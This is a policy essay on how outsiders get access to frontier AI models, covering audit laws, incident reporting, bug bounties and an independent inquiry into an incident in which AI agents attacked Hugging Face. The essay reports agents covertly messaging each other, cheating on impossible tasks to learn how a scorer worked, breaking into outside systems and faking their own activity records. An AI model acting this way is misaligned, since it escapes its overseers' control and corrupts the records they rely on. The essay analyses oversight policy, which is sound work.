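Of the state laws, Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to requiring developers to give outsiders access. From 2028, large frontier developers must have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no public body that approves them, so developers probably choose their own.

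People may disagree about what "financially independent" means. If the developer pays for the audit, the auditor depends on the developer for at least that fee. A firm that audits one developer every year could come to depend heavily on that developer, as accountants do on large clients.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets requirements for verifiers but leaves developers free to refuse to hire any of them. The state's Government Operations Agency can designate organisations as independent verification organisations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verifiers must obtain the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

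The designation could still be useful. A developer that announces an "independent" test by a friendly consultancy would have to explain why it didn't use a designated organisation, at least if journalists or customers asked.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state select up to five organisations to check AI systems against its own standards. The pilot is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to choose whichever organisation seems most lenient, so the reliability of the checks will depend heavily on how closely the state supervises the organisations.

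If California or Connecticut refused to approve an organisation, the organisation could probably challenge the refusal in court, because a public agency would have made the decision under a statute. An approved organisation would have no case against a developer that declined to hire it, since neither law requires developers to hire anyone. In Illinois, a rejected auditor could complain to the state that the developer had broken the law if the developer had no audit at all, but not if it had hired a different auditor.

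### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large frontier developers to have organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give CAISI the main role in licensing evaluators and override some state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, describes a revised FRONTIER bill and two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under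 a licensing system like the one introduced in July, an evaluator could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if the Commerce Department refused to license it, unless Congress ruled that out, but a licensed evaluator probably could not sue over losing work to a more accommodating competitor.

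## What happens to incident reports and requests for an inquiry

People who report a flaw or an accident usually have evidence that a model has already misbehaved, which applicants for access lack. Somebody still has to decide whether to investigate. A report can go to the company that made the model or to a regulator. After a serious incident, the company may let outside investigators in.

### Reporting a flaw to the company

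Suppose the researcher who got dangerous chemical advice in Swahili was using one of Anthropic's models and wants to tell the company. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model, with its live safeguards, to attack. The researcher's report could fail at any of four points:

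1. The researcher has to apply before submitting anything. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis but doesn't list criteria for accepting them.
2. The bounty is for jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to a wide range of harmful questions about biology. Chemical advice in one language falls outside it, however dangerous the advice is.
3. Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and sets the payment with an internal grading rubric.
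4. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without Anthropic's permission they can't reveal a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, and they can't identify other participants.

In its description of the bounty, Anthropic does not promise a deadline, reasons or an appeal at any of these points. Much of the secrecy is sensible, since publishing the test questions or a working jailbreak could help someone who wants a biological weapon. A narrow scope also lets staff concentrate on the worst flaws.

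The non-disclosure agreement matters most when Anthropic rejects a report. In ordinary software security, researchers can pressure a company that ignores them by threatening to publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A bounty participant gives up that option. If Anthropic decides that a jailbreak isn't universal and the participant disagrees, the participant can't even show the jailbreak to another expert without Anthropic's consent.

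Other developers may also need to hear about a flaw, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. In 2025, a year after proposing the safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues called for shared infrastructure to pass a flaw report to every developer it affects (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*). They also called for a standard report form, and for company reporting schemes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

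Companies have since adopted parts of this. Those that signed the EU code of practice have promised not to punish good-faith testing of released models. Anthropic describes its bounty as a central channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks, but it covers only jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models. Shared infrastructure would probably help the Swahili researcher most, but no company can build it alone.

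### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

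- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

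Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the law, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from everyone else. It doesn't have to reply to either group.

From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of incidents, without names. The summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so a report from the public that staff choose not to review won't be included. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to find out whether a company reported an incident.

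The definition is narrow enough to leave out the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told state lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew then. Nobody had died, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had noted in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the hardest element to prove would be a materially increased catastrophic risk.

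Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity records. This makes it easier to argue that there was deception, though the fakes they found were small tests, and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Cal OES later told Mission Local only that SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

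Under this definition, a developer has to judge how serious an incident was before anyone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information. A report can also be very thin, since it needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will take reports from developers and the public. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a report covers the same four items as in California. New York also uses California's definition of a critical safety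 incident, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with Hugging Face.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, because it gives private parties no right to sue, as IRMI notes. The policy tracker PolicyRisk puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also says the new office can make rules requiring follow-up reports after an incident, which could supply details missing from the first report.

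OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies may therefore have to report a hack even if it injures nobody, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026.

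Outsiders can also report problems to the AI Office. Under Article 89, a downstream provider, such as a firm that had built a Swahili tutoring app on the faulty model, can file a complaint. The complaint has to describe the facts and identify which of the Act's provisions the developer broke.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission "may" then use its powers to demand information or test the model.

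EU law also entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution to a reply, but the reply can have as little substance as the one Star Fruit received about bananas.

| Route | Must the authority answer? | Must it explain a decision not to act? | Must it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report to Cal OES | No | No | It must review the report |
| Public report to Cal OES | No | No | No |
| Developer's incident report to the AI Office | The AI Act sets no duty | The AI Act sets no duty | No |
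| Downstream provider's complaint to the AI Office | Yes, under general EU law | Arguably, as in *Automec* | No |
| Scientific panel's alert to the AI Office | The AI Act sets no duty | The AI Act sets no duty | No |

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face incident came from an inquiry that no regulator ordered. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

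OpenAI had been running a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. Many had been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and how they had reasoned. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, or how they broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. OpenAI covered its safeguards in its own report and engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate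 key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The investigators expected to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of transcripts (records of each agent's reasoning and actions) were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then roughly 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
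| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | These transcripts held only a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Agents had faked some of their own records |

According to its published timeline, Redwood Research found the gap on its second visit, when it picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the activity.

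The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but had offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. It confirmed the 30% figure and then invited them back for a third visit. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent, or to a script that an agent had probably written.

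OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators learned this only on their second visit, so until then they were working with evidence that OpenAI had screened by a criterion they didn't know. OpenAI may not have intended to hide anything, since such a search is a natural way to start.

The investigators learned of the faked records only on their third visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their report would have lacked one of its most serious findings, which was also the most relevant to SB 53's deception category.

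### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

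METR stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and the public can't compare the draft with the final report.

The investigators admit in a footnote that they worried about deterring future invitations, and METR adds there that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. The published report is fairly critical of OpenAI, so this worry may have had little effect. But METR had to weigh frankness about this incident against its chances of being allowed to investigate the next one, which an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to do.

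The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models known to have joined the attack. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that Sol's analysis was deceptive, although METR noticed no specific case of this. OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident, so it was unavailable.

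### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before the inquiry's terms were settled, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. METR wanted companies to log cases of agents defying their instructions, and independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. The table compares the access METR proposed, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access it got at OpenAI.

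| METR's proposal | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the message-board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

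OpenAI's inquiry could establish much about what the agents did, but not why training had produced agents that would do it. METR had accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could help get basic facts out quickly.

Anthropic later agreed to something closer to the proposal, for four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It gave METR eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information in interviews with METR. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR needed.

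METR's involvement helped even before that investigation produced any findings. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR in August, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts chosen more broadly and found no other incidents as serious.

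### Investigators who don't need consent

Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October as part of a planned Senate inquiry, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company can decline to answer a letter, though a committee can then issue a subpoena. California's lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over documents, but its purpose is to establish liability, and a settlement might leave most of those documents unpublished.

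In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must by law investigate civil aircraft accidents. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena evidence and hire outside experts. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena proposed a similar federal body for AI. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

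The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. Aircraft makers usually take part in its inquiries because they know their own machines best, and an AI investigator would need OpenAI's engineers for the same reason. But an aircraft maker can't end the inquiry, choose its dates or edit the report. The law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which addresses some of the legal exposure that makes AI companies wary of frank evaluations. When the board recommends a safety measure to the Transportation Department, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

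Deciding what should trigger an investigation is harder for AI than for aviation, because a misbehaving agent may not be as obvious as a plane crash. Arnold and Llerena would require clear triggers and limit each inquiry to the incident that prompted it. If the trigger were deception or increased catastrophic risk, as in SB 53, officials could spend months arguing over whether an inquiry could begin. Unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be a simpler test, since the victim can often prove it without the developer's help. For example, Hugging Face detected the break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

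## Whether private companies should owe public duties

A public agency that refuses applicants by secret rules may have to answer for it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic can do the same without that risk, because constitutional due process and freedom-of-information law bind governments, not companies. The argument for giving developers similar duties has four premises:

1. A developer alone controls what outsiders need to check some risks to the public.
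2. The people it refuses have no adequate substitute.
3. The developer has an interest in what they would find.
4. Anyone with this kind of power should use it by known standards, give reasons and allow a review.

If all four are true, a developer that refuses people access owes them a published standard, a statement of reasons and some way to have the decision reconsidered, but it doesn't follow that the developer has to give them access.

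### Control and substitutes

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model or the logs of a company's internal agents unless the developer agrees or a regulator orders access. But evidence about many other risks is held outside the developer. Kalkar and colleagues note that the organisations using an AI system hold much of the information about its effects, and that often nobody collects it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software firm for data about its own automated system and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records. If control over evidence creates duties, some of those duties fall on suppliers and customers that have never trained a frontier model.

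Researchers also have substitutes for some of what developers refuse them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect its internals and train it further. This is enough to study how a certain kind of training changes models in general, but it is only weak evidence of whether Claude or GPT would change in the same way.

Public interfaces are another substitute. The researcher who got dangerous chemical advice in Swahili did not need permission to find the fault. Explaining it is harder. Hurel and colleagues warn that testers who see only inputs and outputs can mistake the cause. The model's safety training might have included too little Swahili, or a separate filter might work only in English. These problems need different repairs, and the researcher might not be able to tell which one caused the fault.

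Another evaluator can also be a substitute for the public's purposes. If OpenAI turned Apollo away but admitted METR, and METR asked the same questions, Apollo would lose a contract but the public would lose little. However, evaluators may be too similar to one another. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of people who share social networks with company staff, and often share their views about which risks matter. Evaluators with unusual views are therefore the hardest to replace, and companies may also be least willing to admit them.

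Researchers have no substitute for a developer's cooperation when they study a particular closed model's internals, its unreleased versions or its use inside the company. Much ordinary research can be done without that cooperation, which weakens the case for imposing the same duties on every refusal.

### Commercial and security motives

A developer can have non-commercial reasons for refusing a test, even though every developer would prefer a good result. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks in outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after a project ends. A government laboratory with nothing to sell would worry about these risks too.

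A developer can refuse a request both to protect its secrets and to avoid criticism. Suppose it won't let a researcher see a model's activations because they might reveal the model's design. We could ask whether the developer gave the same access to a friendlier applicant with no better security, and whether a less restrictive precaution, such as having the researcher work on the developer's own computers, would have dealt with the risk. We could answer both questions without knowing the developer's motives, but the developer has most of the records we would need. This is a good reason to have someone who can see those records review the refusal.

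Developers and testers sometimes share an interest in finding flaws. Companies pay outsiders to look for them because they would rather learn of a flaw privately than through an attack. Their interests conflict most when a bad result would be published or would delay a release. Evaluators have their own interests too, and one that has built its reputation on exposing companies may be tempted to exaggerate. A developer can reasonably take that into account.

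### The freedom to choose one's own testers

A company can normally turn down a consultant without explaining why, as long as it doesn't discriminate unlawfully. It probably shouldn't owe more to someone who asks for $1,000 of free credits.

The usual answer is that hiring a consultant mostly affects the company and the consultant, while refusing a safety tester can affect people who will never know about the refusal. This is a good answer, but it may prove less than its supporters want. A restaurant can refuse to show a food critic its kitchen, and diners are still fairly safe because a health inspector can enter without permission. If AI had inspectors like that, developers would have a better claim to choose their other outside testers freely. At least on paper, that claim is therefore stronger in the EU, where the AI Office can order access, than in the United States.

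What a company owes also depends on the type of request. A company that opens a programme to the public invites people to spend time preparing applications, so it is fair to expect it to tell them honestly what it is looking for. Apollo negotiates its contracts individually and can ask for reasons as part of the deal. Of the three duties, publishing a standard interferes least with a company's freedom, because the company still writes the standard.

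### Limits that private law already sets

Courts have long limited some private businesses' freedom to refuse customers. Under English common law, innkeepers and carriers had to serve everyone unless they had a reasonable ground for refusing, partly because a traveller turned away at night might find no other inn for miles. Modern law has extended this idea in several ways, but would help only some of the people AI developers turn away.

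| Existing rule | Applicant refused access for the first time | Researcher who loses existing access | Evaluator under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's fair-procedure doctrine | Probably not protected | Possibly, if ordinary testers can't work without the model | Probably not, if other developers would hire it |
| Britain's rule on contractual discretion | Not protected, because there is no contract | Only if the contract calls for a judgement by the developer | Yes, for decisions such as what to redact |
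| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Not protected | Perhaps entitled to reasons; the right to complain is less certain | Not protected |

California has gone furthest in imposing public duties on private bodies. Leon Pinsker, an orthodontist, applied to join the profession's main society. Its members objected that he shared patients with a partner who lacked the required training. Pinsker said he had stopped, but the society rejected him without giving him a chance to prove it. Its only new evidence was a conversation its secretary had with two orthodontists while waiting for lunch.

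In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the society had to tell an applicant why it proposed to reject them and allow a response. Pinsker, the applicant, could legally practise without joining, but membership was a practical necessity for a full career. He won a fair reconsideration of his application, but the court didn't require anything like a trial, and it left the society free to keep its rule about sharing patients.

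The court applied the doctrine to a business in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000). MetLife had removed an obstetrician, Louis Potvin, from its lists of preferred doctors under a contract that let either side withdraw without cause. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife cited his malpractice history, all of which predated the contract. The court held, by four votes to three, that the contract couldn't remove a right to fair procedure. But Potvin had that right only if losing MetLife's approval "significantly impairs the ability of an ordinary, competent physician to practice medicine" in the area. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether it did.

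California courts have since applied the doctrine to private universities, as in *Boermeester v. Carry*. Applying it to an AI company would extend it considerably. The strongest claim would come from a professional bug hunter who had lost access to a restricted model and could show that ordinary, competent bug hunters couldn't earn a living without it. The claim would probably fail if a rival's model were an adequate substitute. An academic refused free credits would have an even weaker case, because the Supreme Court of California noted that people who already have a benefit may get more protection than applicants.

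People who lose an account can't count on ordinary contract law either. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected a user's claims over her deleted tweets and ban. According to Justia, Twitter had reserved the right to close accounts "for any or no reason".

Justice Brown, dissenting in *Potvin*, thought the legislature should decide whether doctors deserved such protection. She argued that MetLife would lose business if it dropped doctors whom patients wanted. That may be true, because patients notice when their doctor is no longer on the list, but an AI company's customers are much less likely to notice that a safety test never happened.

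British law protects people who already have a contract. Renford Braganza, chief engineer on an oil tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic in 2009. His contract denied death benefits if, "in the opinion of the Company", his own wilful act had caused his death. BP decided that he had probably killed himself. The manager responsible relied on an internal report written for a different purpose, to see whether BP could improve its systems.

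In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for Mr Braganza's widow by three to two. It held that a company making this kind of contractual decision must act rationally, in good faith and consistently with the purpose of the contract. Judges should look at how the company decided as well as what it decided, much as they do when reviewing a public body. The court was particularly concerned about abuse because BP had a conflict of interest and far more power than its employee.

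Conflicts of interest and unequal power are just as common in AI testing. Suppose an evaluator's contract, governed by English law, lets the developer redact "confidential" passages. If the developer deleted a finding only because it was embarrassing, the evaluator could argue that the deletion had nothing to do with confidentiality.

But British courts have applied the ruling cautiously in commercial cases, according to *Braganza 10 years on*, by the law firm Travers Smith. A company using its discretion under a contract can often put its own interests first. The rule also doesn't restrict an absolute right, such as a bank's right to call in a loan on three months' notice. An evaluator could therefore challenge an irrational redaction, but probably not a decision to end the contract under a clause that required no reason.

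The EU gives users of online services more detailed rights. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts a user for posting illegal material or breaking its terms must explain the facts and the rule it relied on, and disclose any use of automation. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding.

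These rights fit a researcher whose account a company suspends over jailbreak prompts much better than one it never gave access. Even for the suspended researcher, it is unclear which of the rights apply to a chatbot. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, a first for a chatbot. Articles 20 and 21 cover platforms, not search engines. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued that ChatGPT was a hybrid of the two, which would have given suspended users a better claim under both articles.

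The classification may help researchers more by bringing ChatGPT under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which governs access to data. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter regime, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

European consumer law may also apply to restrictions that a company imposes without notice. *Shadowbanned on X* describes a case in which Twitter reduced the visibility of a paying user's account. The court found it unfair that Twitter's terms let it suspend a paid service for any reason without accountability. A researcher who paid for a personal Claude plan and got covertly weakened answers might make a similar argument. A testing company couldn't make that argument, because the directive the court applied protects only consumers.

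### Gaming, detection and staff time

Since existing law covers so few refusals, legislators would have to create most of these duties. Developers have several reasons to object.

Published criteria can help bad actors qualify, but how much they help depends on the criterion. If a developer says it trusts anyone with a university email address, criminals will steal or buy one. If it asks for two years of published security research, an impostor who knows this still has to produce the research. A developer could therefore publish what applicants must prove but keep its methods for detecting forgeries secret.

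Refusing bad actors also achieves less than it may seem to, because many never apply. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal noted that malicious users can exploit weaknesses that rule-abiding testers avoid. They wanted researchers' protection to depend on their conduct, which companies could judge afterwards. That works for released models with safeguards, but poorly for a model that can break into company networks, because the damage might be done before the company reviews the conduct.

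Giving reasons for a refusal can also reveal how a developer detects fraud. OpenAI's refusal to explain failed Daybreak checks is easiest to defend when it suspects fraud, because an attacker who learns that the passport photo failed but the address passed will know to submit a better photo. Developers could still give a broad reason for most refusals, such as "outside our research topics" or "storage not secure enough", which would show honest applicants what to change without helping dishonest ones much. They could also limit repeat applications to stop people from working out the checks by trial and error.

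Appeals would also take staff time. If a developer refused 3,000 applications a month, a tenth of those applicants appealed, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. The real figure could be much higher, because a chatbot can write an appeal in seconds and applicants would have little reason not to send one. To limit the work, a company could allow one short appeal per application and require new evidence. This would probably satisfy *Pinsker*, in which the Supreme Court of California let associations design their own procedures as long as applicants had a fair chance to respond.

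Justice Brown objected in *Potvin* that insurers couldn't predict when they would owe a doctor a hearing, so they would have to hold one for everybody or abandon their cost-cutting rules. A statute could avoid much of this problem by listing the decisions it covers.

### Whether companies would withdraw access

A harder objection to answer is that developers might close their programmes. If a company owes reasons and appeals only to people who apply to its programme, it can avoid both duties by not having one, and researchers would then be unable to use their right to fair treatment.

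The risk that developers would withdraw programmes rather than accept duties probably varies widely by programme. Developers could lose paying customers if they ended verification programmes such as Daybreak, and would lose evidence to show governments if they ended outside tests. Free research credits bring in no revenue and would be easier to cut. Companies have signed the EU's code of practice despite the duties it gives them towards testers, which is mild evidence against a general retreat. But those duties don't include hearing appeals, so the signings don't show how companies would react to heavier ones.

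Legislators could reduce the risk by imposing the duties on developers that sell a very capable model, rather than on those that run an access programme. A developer would then have to admit a minimum number of qualified testers and treat applicants fairly. This goes further than the four premises, because it requires access as well as fairness. Without some required access, though, the companies that voluntarily offer the most access would have the heaviest duties.

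### Improving the system or replacing it

Some critics would welcome the end of these programmes. They argue that testing on a company's terms gives the company legitimacy it hasn't earned. A bad result usually doesn't oblige the company to do anything, and evaluators need its goodwill to be invited back. The arrangement also leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. In their view, giving rejected evaluators reasons and appeals would only make the arrangement look more respectable.

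The most serious objection concerns who has to prove safety. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that new drugs are safe before selling them, and since 1962 they have also had to show that the drugs work. Few people would accept a system in which a company could sell a drug until an outside chemist, admitted only if the company agreed, found something wrong with it. If an AI developer used its fair appeals process as an argument against a similar law for AI, critics would be right to object.

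But a regulator that demanded proof of safety would need reliable tests and people who could run them, and today's evaluators are developing both. Abandoning their work before such a law exists would also leave the public less informed. For example, people would know less about the Hugging Face break-in if METR and Redwood had refused to investigate on OpenAI's terms. Voluntary testing conflicts with the push for a law mainly when evaluators stay quiet about the limits of their access, or when testing takes money and attention away from legislation.

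Kalkar and colleagues share much of the critics' worry. They argue that as evaluation on company terms becomes normal, its purpose narrows to what developers want to know. They propose that a public or standalone body license evaluators, and that companies pay into a common fund that then pays the evaluators. That body would still have to turn some evaluators away, so replacing the present system wouldn't remove the need for fair refusals.

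## How confidential criteria could be checked

The social network X has already had to show the European Commission its files on rejected researchers. The Commission was investigating how X screened requests for public data, and it demanded the company's internal checklists, its email templates and a table of applications. A rejected applicant could not have obtained any of these.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X approved 12 researchers between August 2023 and May 2024, none of them before 26 January 2024. X's rejection template included a legal requirement that the applicant had supposedly failed to meet and a warning that nobody monitored replies, but no space for details. X argued that it had given every rejected applicant a reason. The Commission thought these reasons had too little detail for applicants to challenge the decision or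 improve their applications.

Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X had mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. X often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. These failures towards researchers accounted for €40 million of the €120 million fine.

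So an outsider with the power to demand records can check how a company applies its criteria. But most requesters need a faster process than the case against X. The table lists seven designs for such checks, several of which would work best together.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What the requester learns | What the reviewer can order | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, confidential thresholds | The thresholds, if the company shares them | What to prove, but not how much is enough | Nothing | The company raises the threshold for people it dislikes |
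| Coded reasons | The codes, and the files if it has access | Which criterion they failed | Nothing | Staff use the vaguest code |
| Deadline, with silence counted as refusal | The dates | That they can now appeal | Nothing | The company refuses everyone on the last day |
| Second internal decider | The whole file | Whether the decision stands | A different decision | Colleagues back each other |
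| Independent access board | The file and the thresholds | A decision with reasons | Access or a new decision, depending on its rules | The company picks the board |
| Closed hearing with an advocate | All the evidence, including secrets | A summary at most | Whatever the law allows | The advocate can't ask the requester about the secrets |
| Published totals | Counts of decisions | How people like them usually fare | Nothing | Broad categories hide the differences |

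### Criteria, codes and deadlines

The developer that refused the two university researchers grey-box access never explained what it meant by "secure storage". It could say which risks it considers without revealing exactly how much security is enough. It would help to use a matrix by Hurel and colleagues, which rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access. The researchers could look up the risks of the access they wanted and describe their precautions against each one.

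The developer would keep its pass marks confidential, which limits gaming but also lets it change a pass mark for a particular applicant. It could rule this out by giving an outside reviewer a dated copy of the pass marks before applications open. The reviewer could then compare each refusal with the pass mark in force on the day of the refusal.

With coded reasons, the researchers would know which criterion they had failed. Security vetting works partly this way in the United States, where officials judge applicants for clearances against 13 published guidelines, each with a letter. Someone refused under Guideline F knows that the concern is their finances, even if some of the evidence is classified. Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, also gave people refused a clearance the right to a written explanation as detailed as national security allowed.

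When people ask to see official EU documents, the European Commission must similarly justify every full or partial refusal under at least one exception listed in the law. Such a list is useful only if its categories are narrow. If a developer could mark nearly every refusal "security", the researchers would learn little more than they did from the unsigned email.

Deadlines matter because people often can't appeal until they have a decision. Under the EU's rules on access to documents, a missed deadline counts as a refusal, so the applicant can go to court or to the European Ombudsman. Anthropic tells applicants for research credits to treat silence as a refusal, but it sets no deadline, so they don't know when to stop waiting.

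People can also lose their case by waiting. Democracy Reporting International, a group that studies elections, lost its first German lawsuit over access to X's data because it sued too late. It tried again for a project on the Hungarian elections, and in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it access until the end of June, with no limit on quantity (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

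In the X case, the Commission treated more than two months as undue delay, according to the German article *Digital Services Act*. A two-month wait would be too long for pre-release testing, where an evaluator may have only a week with the model.

### A second decision-maker

The easiest review to arrange is to have someone else at the company re-examine the decision. This should catch simple mistakes, such as a misread document, without revealing confidential information to outsiders. It is less likely to catch a bad policy, because the second person usually works for the same managers as the first.

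It also helps if the second person comes from a different team. Anthropic sends appeals against bans to its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, and that team also enforces the rules. The American order on clearances allowed a more independent review, by a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An AI company could copy this by adding a researcher and a lawyer who have no part in screening.

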